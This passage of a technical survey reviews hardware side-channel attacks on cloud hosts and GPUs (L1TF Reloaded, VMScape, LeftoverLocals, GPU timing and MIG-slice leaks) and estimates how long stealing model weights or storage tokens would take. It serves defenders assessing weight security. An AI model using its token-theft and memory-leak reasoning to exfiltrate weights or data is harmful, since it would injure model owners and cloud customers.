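The researchers could read about one byte per second. They configured the attack for a Google server with 825 gigabytes of memory. Reading all of it at that rate would take about 26,000 years, so they had to locate the key without searching through the memory for it.

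The researchers followed the records that operating systems keep about their own programs. The hypervisor's records of the attacker's VM led to a list of everything running on the server, including the victim's VM. From there they found the victim's page tables, its list of programs, the web server Nginx and finally Nginx's private key. One misread address would have led them to the wrong part of memory, so every few steps they checked that the new record matched what they expected, for example that it pointed back to the previous one.

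An attacker who works this way needs no prior knowledge of the victim, because the attack reveals which VMs are on the server and what they are running. But the researchers had to work out how Google's and Amazon's modified versions of Linux arrange these records, which they did by comparing leaked data with the same records on their own server. They had to do this manual work only once for each provider, because the arrangement was the same across hosts.

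Hertogh and colleagues attacked only their own VMs, on whole servers they rented from AWS and Google through ordinary accounts, so no other customer's data was at risk. Both companies gave permission and knew in advance which machines the researchers would attack and when, but gave them no inside information. Both companies confirmed that servers rented to one customer use the same hardware and software as shared ones. A real attacker would first have to get a VM onto the victim's server, which these tests did not cover.

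On Google Cloud, the researchers ran the attack 28 times on six N1 servers. It recovered the complete key in 25 runs and failed at the first step in the other three. The successful runs took 14.2 hours on average.

| Step | Average time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Find where the half-Spectre code starts reading | 10.9 hours | 76.3% |
| Find the victim's VM | 2.6 hours | 18.3% |
| Find the web server inside it | 0.3 hours | 2.2% |
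| Read the key | 0.4 hours | 3.2% |

The first step involves guessing an address and took anywhere from half an hour to three days.

These servers were mostly idle, so the researchers repeated the test with three more VMs that kept the caches, disk and network as busy as possible, while an outside machine contacted the web server 100 times a second. All ten runs recovered the key, in 15.2 hours on average. Noise was the main obstacle in the Cloud Run experiments, where the attacker watched a cache that all cores share. Noise matters much less here, probably because other customers' programs run on other cores and cannot disturb the attacker's L1 cache.

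Reading one byte per second, the attack got about 95% of the bytes right on AWS and on the researchers' own server, but only about half on Google Cloud. Google confirmed that one of its unpublished defences caused the difference. The defence did not protect the key, because the researchers could tell when they had read it correctly. The private key is built from two large prime numbers, and a number with a wrong byte is almost never prime.

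The researchers worked on both clouds for several months. Amazon and Google told them that no monitoring system had detected the attack, although Google has monitored for certain kinds of L1TF attack since 2018.

### Why AWS lost no customer data

On AWS, the researchers attacked a C5 server. They could read the hypervisor's memory and learned that two other VMs were on the server, but they could not read the contents of either VM.

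The difference lies in the hypervisor's page table. Linux normally gives its kernel entries for all of the server's physical memory, including every VM's. Half-Spectre code can make the hypervisor load any memory that has an entry. AWS removes the entries for customers' memory, a measure called unmapping, so its hypervisor has no address from which to load that memory.

In its description of the Nitro System, AWS says this design provides "natural immunity" to L1TF. The test supports the claim for the victims' main memory, but the attack still read the hypervisor's data, so "immunity" is too strong. An attacker could use such data to exploit other flaws. For example, it can reveal where the attacker's own VM lies in physical memory, which helps in planning a Rowhammer attack.

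AWS has not told the researchers exactly which memory it unmaps. They found that customers' memory was missing from the kernel's main map, and that AWS does not keep the contents of a VM's registers in the record where Linux normally stores them. They did not check whether fragments of customers' data remain elsewhere, such as in input and output buffers. The hypervisor's record of one victim VM was absent from the main map but still mapped in another region, where they read it. That record held no customer data, but being able to read it suggests that AWS's protection depends on finding every place where a copy might be mapped. Hertogh and colleagues urge AWS to publish the details.

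Google responded by adding address-space isolation on its processors vulnerable to L1TF. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Address Space Isolation* (2024) describes the technique as dividing memory into sensitive and non-sensitive parts. The hypervisor normally runs with a restricted page table that has no entries for the sensitive part. When it needs sensitive data, it switches to a full page table and takes the time-consuming precautions only then.

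AWS's hypervisor does its normal work without entries for customers' memory, whereas Google's can regain them whenever it switches. Google's approach therefore depends on classifying memory correctly and on protecting the periods around each switch, which Hertogh and colleagues single out for providers to examine carefully. No one appears to have published a test of L1TF Reloaded against Google's approach. Neither approach hides the hypervisor's own data.

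Microsoft had described a similar defence for Azure seven years earlier, as part of HyperClear. Besides core scheduling, HyperClear has two other parts (Microsoft, 2018). The hypervisor keeps a separate set of page tables for each virtual processor, with entries only for that processor's data. When a customer runs VMs inside a VM, the hypervisor also overwrites any private data it has copied, such as register contents, before it returns control.

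If HyperClear works as described, half-Spectre code in Microsoft's hypervisor could not load either another customer's memory or hypervisor secrets unrelated to the attacker's VM. In principle, this protection is stronger than AWS's unmapping. But the researchers did not test Azure, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a statement about L1TF Reloaded. Microsoft has since extended HyperClear to cover further processor flaws and deployed the updates on Azure.

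### The companies' answers and the limits of the fix

The researchers notified Amazon and Google in May 2025 and presented the attack that August at WHY2025, a hacker conference in the Netherlands. Saidi wrote for AWS in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data on Nitro was not at risk and that they did not need to do anything. Amazon had sponsored part of the work and called it "impressive", according to CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data*.

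Google said it had applied new fixes to the affected systems, including Google Cloud. In a bulletin quoted in Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025), Google said it had been studying the remaining risk from L1TF since 2018. Google paid the researchers $151,515. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud* reports that this was the first award at the highest level of Google's reward programme for cloud flaws.

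Both companies also installed the researchers' Linux patch, which removes the piece of half-Spectre code used in the attack. The patch should not slow the hypervisor, but it leaves any other half-Spectre code in place. In 2020, Google tried to remove all the half-Spectre code it could find in KVM, the Linux hypervisor that both clouds build on, but it missed the piece the researchers later used or did not recognise it as dangerous. Half-Spectre code is an ordinary check before reading a list, so programmers keep adding new instances, and no scanning tool is guaranteed to find them all.

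Hertogh and colleagues prefer defences, such as unmapping, that work whatever code the attacker finds. Another is to run the hypervisor on its own cores, away from customers' programs, which would also protect the hypervisor's own data. Members of the group had earlier built such a system, called Quarantine, but its published results do not include its performance on servers that host more than one VM, as nearly all cloud servers do.

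Replacing old processors would also end the problem. The researchers found that four of AWS's ten general-purpose instance types with Intel processors, and four of Google's 20, may run on chips vulnerable to L1TF. Neither company publishes how many vulnerable servers it has. The researchers had no trouble getting one on AWS, even though the C5 type they chose also runs on newer chips.

### What a thief could take from a model's owner

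No one has stolen a model with L1TF Reloaded, so any estimate for weights is inferred from the theft of the web server's key.

At one byte per second, copying the 16 GB reference model would take 507 years and the 8.3 MB adapter 96 days. Copying them on Google Cloud, where half the bytes were wrong, would have taken longer. The researchers spent about 24 minutes reading the key's two prime numbers, which total 256 bytes, so each correct byte took roughly six seconds. At that pace, the reference model would take about 3,000 years and the 8.3 MB adapter about 19 months. A thief also couldn't check a weight with anything like the prime-number test, so they would have to read each weight several times to find the most common value.

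Renting more VMs on the same server would speed up the copying, because each would have its own core and could read a different part of the model. The researchers did not test whether 20 VMs could do this without slowing each other down. If they could, at one byte per second each, they would read 8.3 MB in about five days and 264 MB in about five months, but the reference model would still take 25 years.

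The weights would also have to be in main memory. They are always there while a model runs on the CPU. When a model runs on a GPU, its weights pass through main memory as the serving program loads them, and the operating system may keep a copy of the file in spare memory afterwards. However, L1TF cannot read the GPU's own memory, and servers with recent GPUs generally have processors too new to have the flaw.

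A thief would do better to look for credentials than to copy the weights from memory, which would take years. The serving program needs a key or access token to fetch the weights from the provider's storage service, and it often keeps this in main memory. At six seconds per byte, the thief could read a 1,000-byte token in less than two hours after finding it. If the storage service accepted the token from any machine, the thief could then download the whole reference model in about two minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. The theft would take about a day, most of it spent finding the token.

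The same reasoning applies to a key that decrypts a stored copy of the weights, although the thief would still need access to that copy. It also applies to an employee's login if the login is in a shared server's memory.

Short-lived tokens give only limited protection, even though the attack takes 14 hours on average. The thief spends most of that time on preparation and reads the token only at the end, so a token renewed an hour earlier could still be valid. An owner can protect the model better by configuring the storage service to accept requests only from the company's own machines. A download with a stolen token also leaves an entry in the service's logs, unlike the memory attack.

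### VMScape and the attacks of 2026

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, which attacks a different part of the host. Hypervisors often rely on a helper such as QEMU, an ordinary program on the host that simulates disks and other devices for a VM. Processors use past jumps to predict where a program will jump next. Chip makers had tried to stop a VM from influencing predictions for the host, but the separation was incomplete, so a malicious VM could still steer the predictions for QEMU and read QEMU's memory.

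The attack leaks 32 bytes per second with 98.7% accuracy, according to SC Media, which lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake as affected. The attack succeeded in 43% of attempts. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes) to obtain a disk encryption key on a Zen 4 machine.

VMScape is faster than L1TF Reloaded and works on much newer chips, but the researchers read only the memory of a helper program on the host and did not read another customer's VM. The disk key still matters to a model's owner, because anyone who has it and a copy of the disk can decrypt the files. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing measures can stop the attack on Intel processors, and that Intel's engineers were working with Linux's developers to apply them. AWS may be less exposed to this kind of attack, since Nitro handles networking and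 storage on separate cards.

No attack from 2026 appears to have repeated the theft between VMs on a large cloud. The closest case involved Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs for many customers. Cloudflare runs some of these programs in the same process, separated only by software, which is a weaker boundary than a VM. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* reports that researchers used a Spectre attack on the live service to read an access token from a neighbouring program that they also controlled. They reached 12 bits per second, 360 times the rate of a 2021 attack.

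Cloudflare (2026) describes the work as a reassessment done in 2024 and 2025 that led to new defences, including hardware protection for separate regions of memory within a process. The company found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years.

Interrupt Injection, which Trujillo and Yan of MIT published in August 2026, lets an ordinary program read the Linux kernel's memory. The program times an interrupt, which makes the processor pause its current work, to arrive just after the processor has cleared its record of past jumps. The program can then corrupt that record again before the kernel uses it. On an AMD Zen 2 machine with all the default defences against this type of Spectre attack, the researchers read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. They obtained the file that holds the system's password hashes in five of ten attempts.

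In principle, a hostile container could use this attack to read its neighbours' data, because containers share a kernel and Linux's kernel normally maps all physical memory. The attack does not cross from one VM to another, but it is a concern for hosting companies that put several customers' containers on one rented machine. Linux now includes a fix.

The table applies the copying-time formula to all four attacks, as if each could read weights at the rate its developers measured.

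| Attack | Memory that researchers read | Processors | Leak rate | 8.3 MB adapter | 16 GB reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1TF Reloaded | Another VM | Intel up to Coffee Lake | 1 byte per second | 96 days | 507 years |
| VMScape | Helper program on the host | AMD Zen 1 to 5, Intel Coffee Lake | 32 bytes per second | 3 days | 16 years |
| Cloudflare Workers attack | Another program in the same service | Not specified | 1.5 bytes per second | 64 days | 338 years |
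| Interrupt Injection | Kernel of the same machine | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second | 18 days | 93 years |

Researchers keep finding new flaws of this kind, including on recent hardware. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Branch Target Reuse, an attack by VUSec on compilers that generate code while a program runs, such as those in browsers and the operating system's kernel.

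In November 2026, Google Cloud warned of three flaws in AMD's Turin server processors that could leak data between processes inside a VM. This time the provider could not fix everything itself, so customers have to patch the operating system in their VMs and then stop and start the VMs, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). A company that runs a model server for months without restarting it would remain exposed to any untrusted code in the same VM.

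## GPUs shared by turns: timing traces and leftover memory

L1TF Reloaded and similar attacks cannot reach a GPU's own memory, which holds the weights of most large models. To learn about a model there, a thief can start by running a program on the same GPU. When several programs share an NVIDIA GPU, the driver makes them take turns by default, which is called time-slicing. Researchers have learned about another program's model from the length of that program's turns and, on some other makers' GPUs, by reading data it left behind.

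### What two programs share

A program sends a GPU its work as a series of small tasks, such as single matrix multiplications. The driver lists the programs that have work waiting, and a scheduler in the chip gives each program on the list a turn with all the compute units (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*).

Turns have a maximum length but can end early. *Berth* (2026) reports measurements on a data-centre GPU whose scheduler switched to another program as soon as the current one had nothing to run. The image-recognition network ResNet-50 kept this GPU busy for 68% of the 5.3 milliseconds it took to answer a request. Another program could take over in the gaps between its tasks. The length of a turn therefore depends on what the program is computing.

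The programs also share hardware inside the chip. All compute units use the same second-level cache, so one program's data can push out another's. Performance counters record events such as cache misses. A program can read the counts only for its own tasks, but its cache-miss count rises when another program has displaced its data. Each compute unit also has a scratch memory, typically 16 to 64 kilobytes, where a task keeps data it will soon reuse.

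*Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads* (2021) found that two programs could take turns only if their combined needs fitted on the chip, even though they never ran at the same time. According to the study, this is probably because their data stays on the GPU between turns, as moving it would take too long. Leaving the data there is safe only if the GPU prevents the next program from reading it. Separate address spaces protect the GPU's main memory, but scratch memory needs clearing before another program uses it.

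### Early attacks, 2018 to 2020

Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Rendered Insecure*, used the performance counters to spy on a small neural network during training. Their program ran at the same time as the victim's on one GPU under MPS, competed with it for the caches and compute units, and read its own counters. The attack recovered only the number of neurons in the network's input layer, which ranged from 64 to 65,536. A classifier estimated this number from the counter readings and was right 88.6% of the time on average.

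*Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (2019), an extended version of the study, found that the counters also revealed information under time-slicing. After the victim's turn, the spy's next task ran less efficiently, by an amount that depended on the victim's model.

The researchers' university, UC Riverside (2018), reported that NVIDIA planned a patch to let administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters. Leaky DNN, a 2020 attack, got around this restriction. According to Kim and colleagues, the attackers installed an older, unpatched driver in their own VM. They then inferred design settings of three networks, including VGG16, that another VM was training on the same GPU. The leaked details included the types and order of the layers, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. The patch failed because tenants who control a VM may also be able to choose its driver.

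Attackers can identify a model without counters. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization*, repeatedly timed a simple task in one VM while another VM ran one of five well-known image networks. Two of their classifiers identified the network from these timings every time. The test used only two VMs and a small GPU built into an Intel desktop processor, but the VMs took turns using the GPU, as customers do on Azure's fractional GPUs and apparently on AWS's. Each VM had its own GPU memory and software, yet the timings still revealed how busy the other VM was.

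### Timing a neighbour's turns

TIMESLICE-SANDWICH does not require competition for a cache or a compute unit. The spy program runs an empty loop that uses almost no memory, and records the time before and after it. If the loop is short enough to finish within one turn, the victim has no effect on the result. If it lasts slightly longer than a turn, the GPU interrupts it, gives the victim a turn and then lets the loop finish. The spy then measures

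measured time = loop's own time + victim's turn + about 0.2 milliseconds of overhead

The spy's loop takes a known time when it runs alone, so the spy can calculate the length of the victim's turn. Repeating the measurement gives a long series of turn lengths. Kim and colleagues did this without special privileges and found the same maximum turn, about 2 milliseconds, on all three NVIDIA cards they tested.

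The series reflects the network's design. VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its runs of long turns lasted for more measurements. Adding normalisation steps between VGG-13's layers produced an extra group of shorter turns.

The researchers used these differences to identify whole networks rather than reconstruct them layer by layer. They recorded 100 training passes for each of 20 public image networks and trained a classifier to recognise the patterns. Given a new recording, the classifier picks one of the 20 networks, so it would name the wrong one if the victim used an original design. Its answer reveals at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information, and running the attack for longer would not recover any weights.

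For each network, precision is the share of the classifier's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of that network's recordings that the classifier recognises. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier averaged 94.31% precision and 94.50% recall, for an F1 score of 94.40%. The F1 score is high only if both precision and recall are high. Random guessing among 20 networks would score about 5%. The victim's choice of training images made little difference. The score was 94.80% when the attacker had rehearsed with the same images and 94.00% when the images were new.

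Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. The researchers ran one, two or three background programs on one of the cards, both while training the classifier and during the attack.

| Background programs | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None (average of three cards) | 94.40% |
| Same number in rehearsal and attack | 85.87% |
| Different numbers in rehearsal and attack | 67.67% |
| One in rehearsal, three in the attack (worst case) | 50.16% |
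| Average of all nine noisy combinations | 73.74% |

An attacker might reduce this problem by checking how many programs are active and using a classifier trained under similar conditions. An ordinary user can get the count from NVIDIA's monitoring tool.

These tests used consumer GPUs in a desktop computer, and the victim was training a network rather than answering requests. Training is easier to attack because it repeats the same computation many times, whereas requests to a served model arrive irregularly and vary in length.

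Under MPS, the attack detected nothing when both programs used CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing, because the programs no longer took turns. Graphics programs cannot join MPS, so they still took turns with the spy program, which could identify websites in a victim's browser. The 2018 attack on the counters showed that MPS allows other leaks. *Veiled Pathways* describes side channels under MPS through the parts of a GPU that encode and decode video and images. Programs without administrator rights can read how busy these parts are.

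### From a model's name to its instructions

In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied the same technique to a language model on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. The model acted as an agent that could take actions such as deleting files or sending messages. Its hidden instructions told it either to ask for approval before such actions or to go ahead without asking. The researchers tried to determine which instruction was active without seeing the model's inputs or answers.

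The model was a mixture of experts, and the hidden instruction affected which experts ran. The serving software ran each expert separately, so the instruction changed the timing. In the main test, the attack identified the instruction with 94.17% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This could help an attacker find agents that act without asking.

The attacker had to know both possible instructions, the exact tasks and the order of requests, and had to rehearse on the same GPU. The attack also required that no other customer's program be using the GPU at the time. It revealed only which of two known settings was in use, which is even less information than identifying one network out of 20.

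The spying was also easy to notice because it raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. When the spy measured less often, the response time rose only to 3.8 seconds, but the spy's accuracy fell to 62.5%. An owner who monitors response times might detect an attack accurate enough to be useful, though a busy, harmless program on the same GPU can also slow a model down.

### LeftoverLocals: reading a neighbour's scratch memory

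Unlike timing traces, leftover data can expose the numbers a model is working with. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes GPUs that did not clear their scratch memory between tasks. A program could read whatever the previous program had left there, even if the two ran in different containers or belonged to different users.

The amount of leftover data a program can recover depends on the size of the GPU. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of scratch memory each, so a single reading could recover about 5.5 megabytes (MB). Researchers attacked a language model with 7 billion parameters on this card. Their program read about 181 MB for each query, which they used to reconstruct the model's answers.

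The attacker first had to identify the model. Each of its roughly 33 layers left about 2.5 MB of weights in scratch memory, or around 80 MB in total. Trail of Bits considered this enough to recognise a public model, whose complete weights the attacker could then download.

The attacker next needed the input to the model's last layer, which turns the earlier layers' output into the next word. This input was only about 4 KB, so it fit entirely in the scratch memory, unlike the layer's weights, which took up about 128 MB. The attacker then repeated the layer's calculation with the stolen input and the downloaded weights to get the word.

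The reconstructed text was close to the original, but some words were missing or appeared twice, and others came out as related words, such as one company's name in place of another's. The researchers had replaced the matrix-multiplication code in llama.cpp, the program that ran the model, with a version that used scratch memory in a more typical way. The original code would have required a more complicated attack.

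For a private model, the 80 MB of weights matters more than the answers. This is much more than the attacks on main memory recovered, but some layers had hundreds of megabytes of weights, of which the attacker saw only 2.5 MB. At 80 MB per pass through the model, 200 passes would yield as much data as the 16 GB reference model contains, but they would produce a copy only if each pass left different pieces behind. The attacker would probably keep finding many of the same fragments, because a model performs much the same operations for every word.

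A small adapter could be more exposed. If the 8.3 MB adapter were spread over a few dozen layers, each layer's share would be a few hundred kilobytes, which would fit in this card's scratch memory. The serving software would have to put the adapter in that memory, and the attacker would have to read it at the right moments. No one appears to have tested this.

### Which makers were affected, and what they fixed

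Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and coordinated with the makers for about four months before publishing.

| Maker | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leaked | Optional protection, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Leaked | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips; an M2 laptop still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Leaked | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak in these tests, but Google found one on other devices | Software fix in December 2023 |
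| NVIDIA | No leak found | Said its devices were unaffected |
| Arm | Unexplained data, but no confirmed leak | Said its devices were unaffected |
| Intel | No leak found | No statement on whether its devices were affected |

NVIDIA may have avoided the problem because researchers had found similar leaks in its GPUs years earlier. This matters to cloud customers because the fractional GPUs from AWS, Google and Azure described earlier all use NVIDIA chips. Trail of Bits thought many cloud systems were probably safe but could not confirm it, because providers disclose little about how they share GPUs. The company did observe the leak on Linux servers with several users. A hosting company that ran different customers' containers on one unpatched AMD GPU would therefore have been exposed.

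AMD took longest to provide updates for all its products. Its security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, lists a first update for the MI300X data-centre GPU in May 2024. The MI210, another data-centre GPU, did not get complete protection between VMs until June 2025. The Windows update for the consumer card in the demonstration arrived that month, almost 17 months after the public disclosure. AMD was still aiming to update some older cards in October 2025.

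AMD's update leaves the protection off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on after installing the update. A customer who rents a share of an AMD GPU would have to ask the provider whether the protection is on. No newer leak of the same kind appears to be public, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because GPUs have no common security standard or test for leftover data.

### Defences and their costs

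Clearing scratch memory stops LeftoverLocals if no other program can run before the memory is cleared. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs already cleared it, but as a separate task after the victim's, so an attacker could read the memory in between. AMD's new mode clears data between programs and prevents them from running at the same time. The company expects the second measure to reduce speed more than the first, especially when many programs would otherwise have run in parallel, but gives no figure. Owners can also make their own GPU code clear the memory, though much of that code is in libraries they did not write.

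Restricting performance counters does not slow the GPU, but developers need the counters to find out why their programs are slow. Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested a compromise on a related source of information, the amount of free GPU memory. Their spy had used it to identify 50 websites. When limited to two readings per second, the spy still had a precision of about 40%. Combining a limit on readings with reporting memory only in steps of 4 MB reduced precision to almost 4%. The researchers expected similar limits to work for the counters, but did not test them on the neural-network attack.

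These restrictions do not affect TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, which needs only a clock. NVIDIA could make its timing functions less precise or close them to ordinary users, but Kim and colleagues warn that attackers may find another clock. They suggest giving every program turns of the same length, so that the spy always measures the same value. They did not measure how much GPU time this would waste, but in the ResNet-50 example, the GPU would sit idle for about a third of the time it took to answer a request if the scheduler could not switch during the program's gaps.

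Model owners can also make their software's work more uniform. Fu and colleagues found that a common serving program that combines the work of the selected experts launched the same 216 tasks at each of 360 steps, whichever experts it used. They did not test whether this stops their attack. In a separate experiment, they moved the approval rule out of the model and into ordinary software that checked each proposed action. The model then received the same instructions under both settings, and their classifier did no better than guessing.

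The most reliable protection is not to share the GPU with strangers, which means paying for a whole chip even if the model needs only a fraction of it. When Fu and colleagues ran their spy program on a second GPU in the same server, it detected no activity from the victim. But a separate GPU does not remove every timing leak, since the attack on answer lengths worked between GPUs through the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* reports, however, that this leak was too weak to detect on a production serving system whose traffic came in bursts.

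Kim and colleagues also recommend giving each customer a separate MIG slice. Fu and colleagues' spy program detected none of the victim's turns from a neighbouring slice. However, their main attack worked when both programs shared a slice, which can happen on a fully rented Google G4 chip.

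## GPUs split in hardware: leaks between Multi-Instance GPU slices

Programs in different Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) slices run side by side, so giving each customer a separate slice stops a spy from timing a neighbour's turns on the GPU. But the slices on a chip still share some hardware and software. Researchers running a program in one slice have timed its use of these shared parts to identify the model in another slice and estimate how much text it processed, but they have not copied any weights this way.

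### What NVIDIA says MIG separates

NVIDIA's user guide promises each slice "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system" (quoted in Zhang, Allen and colleagues, *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, 2023). The guide lists the ports that connect compute units to memory, the banks of the second-level (L2) cache, the memory controllers and the address buses. In its white paper on the A100, the first GPU with MIG, NVIDIA recommends the feature to cloud providers and says that one client "cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients".

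In 2022, NVIDIA's H100 introduced a second generation of MIG, designed so that a single slice can serve as a confidential-computing environment. According to *Behind Bars*, a 2026 conference paper by Gu, Levine and colleagues, NVIDIA claims that this design also stops cache attacks. The researchers tested MIG without confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver that combines the two.

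NVIDIA promises that one slice can neither read another's memory nor affect its speed. The first promise requires correct page tables. The second is harder to keep because it requires a separate copy of every component that both slices use, including components that the user guide does not list. The attacks described below break only the second promise.

### The address-translation cache

Looking up addresses in page tables takes time, so a GPU keeps recent translations in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). Zhang and colleagues examined the TLBs because NVIDIA's list of separated parts did not include them.

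The A30 and A100 data-centre GPUs have three levels of TLB. The first two levels serve groups of compute units that belong to a single slice. All compute units on the chip share the third level, even when MIG is on. A memory access took fewer than 850 clock cycles if the third level held the translation and more than 1,250 if it did not. A program in one slice can push out translations that a program in another slice needs, and the second program can measure the delay.

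Zhang and colleagues used these delays as a covert channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG slices. They placed three of their own accounts on one A100. The channel carried 31,360 bits per second between two slices, with an error rate of 0.23%. It still carried 25,420 bits per second when the sender's slice was also training an image-recognition network.

Other programs hardly disturbed the channel because they rarely use the third level. The second level can hold translations for 64 gigabytes (GB) of memory, more than any slice on these chips has. For the same reason, a spy can learn little about an ordinary program after it has started up. The researchers recorded the first 30 seconds of training in a neighbouring slice and identified which of six machine-learning frameworks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, the victim was using. They were right every time, even when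 the victim trained a different network on different images. The experiments identified only the framework, which anyone can download, although Gu and colleagues later described this as identifying the victim's model.

Zhang and colleagues told NVIDIA about the shared TLB in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket but had sent no further news by the time Zhang's team published. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which has an NVIDIA co-author, found that competition for this TLB also slows programs in different slices, even without an attacker. That contradicts the promise that clients cannot affect each other's work.

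According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA says it has dealt with the TLB leak on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. For older chips, Zhang and colleagues built a program that runs in a spare slice, monitors the shared TLB and floods it with noise when it detects unusual activity. The program disrupted the covert channel without slowing other customers' workloads, but the provider cannot rent out the slice it occupies.

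### Memory barriers that cross the cache partition

Gu and colleagues first confirmed that MIG divides the L2 cache as NVIDIA describes. A program in one slice could not push another slice's data out of the cache, so Prime+Probe, the method used in the Cloud Run experiments, does not work between slices.

They then found that when a program on an H100 issues memory barriers, some memory reads in other slices take slightly longer. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. Programs rarely issue barriers themselves, but on Hopper GPUs the driver appears to do so whenever a program launches a task. These launches slowed the spy's reads by only 0.7% on average. The timing of ordinary reads varied too much to show such a small difference reliably, but the researchers found a type of read whose timing was steady enough.

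Even GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 tasks in one test run. The timing pattern of these launches depends on the model's design, so the researchers trained a classifier to identify models from it. Using three-second recordings, they identified which of 20 public models was running, with an F1 score of 94.28%.

When a model answers, it first processes the whole prompt in long tasks, then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in many short tasks. The researchers used the length of the second phase to estimate the number of tokens in the answer. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, they got the exact number 97.4% of the time.

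This works only if the server answers one request at a time. If it handles several at once, a spy may see when each answer ends but cannot tell which prompt it belongs to. Programs in other slices also add noise. When used as a covert channel, the barriers carried up to 1,570 bits per second, but as few as 770 when two other programs were busy.

The spying worked on the H100 and the newer H200 but not on the A30 or A100, where launching a task does not trigger barriers, so customers cannot assume that a newer chip leaks less. Gu and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential for three months. The researchers suggest that a victim rent a second slice and issue barriers there at random to hide the signal. Developers could also merge a model's tasks into fewer, longer ones, but that would take a lot of work, and many tasks come from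 libraries whose code NVIDIA does not publish.

### Page migration on Grace Hopper

NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chip combines a 72-core processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, which helps when a model and its working data do not fit in GPU memory. The system moves frequently used data from there into the GPU's own memory, where the GPU can access it faster. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that these moves leak information between slices in two ways.

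Hardware counters determine when data moves. Each one counts the GPU's accesses to one 2-megabyte (MB) region of the processor's memory. When the count reaches 256, the default threshold, the GPU notifies its driver, which copies the region's most recently used 64 kilobytes into GPU memory.

The researchers found that the chip has only 256 counters, in eight groups of 32, and that all MIG slices share them. Together the counters can track 512 MB at a time. When a group is full and a program accesses a new region, the chip reassigns one of the group's counters and discards its count. Suppose a spy has accessed one of its own pages 200 times when a neighbour's activity takes over the counter. Another 56 accesses will then not move the page, as they otherwise would, because the count has restarted from zero. Reading the page still takes as long as before, so the spy can tell that it has not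 moved and that a neighbour has been using regions in the same group.

The second leak is in the driver. On Grace Hopper, customers who share the GPU run in containers, each with its own slice, and one driver on the host moves pages for all of them. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software would give each customer a separate driver, but it does not support Arm processors like the one in this chip. The driver may have to finish a neighbour's request before it can move the spy's page. When the neighbour was idle, the spy could access the page another 20 to 30 times before it moved. The delay grew when the neighbour launched tasks or allocated memory.

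Nazaraliyev and colleagues built a covert channel from each leak. The counters carried about 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5%. When the sender used two groups, they carried 15,500 bits per second with an error rate of about 5%. The driver's delays carried about 8,100 bits per second with an error rate of 4%, but only about half of the attempts succeeded, because the sender could not control how busy the driver was.

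The delays also revealed information about neighbours that did not cooperate. Trained classifiers identified which of 25 GPU programs a neighbour was running with almost 94% accuracy, and which of 20 language models with up to 94%. They could even identify which of 25 programs a neighbour was running only on the CPU, with up to 89% accuracy.

The researchers got these results on the same machine they used to train their classifiers. When they trained one on recordings from CloudLab, a research service, and tested it on another provider's Grace Hopper machine, it identified the language model 72% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. This classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which happens only once if a company keeps its server running for weeks.

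The researchers also estimated how much text a model had processed, counting the prompt and answer together. In a test of 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that handled one request at a time, their estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average. Most of the variation in total length came from the answers, which ranged from 9 to 128 tokens. The spy detected the end of an answer when the victim's program shut down its work on the GPU. A server that keeps running between requests might not give the same signal.

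The researchers could tell with about 94% accuracy which of ten small programs was running from the counters themselves, but they had to change the programs to keep their data in the kind of memory that the counters track. A spy would observe little through the counters about a model that fits entirely in GPU memory.

The table compares the covert channels with what a spy learned without a cooperating sender.

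| Study | What the slices share | GPUs | Covert channel, bits per second | What a spy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Third-level TLB | A30, A100 | 31,360 | Which of six frameworks |
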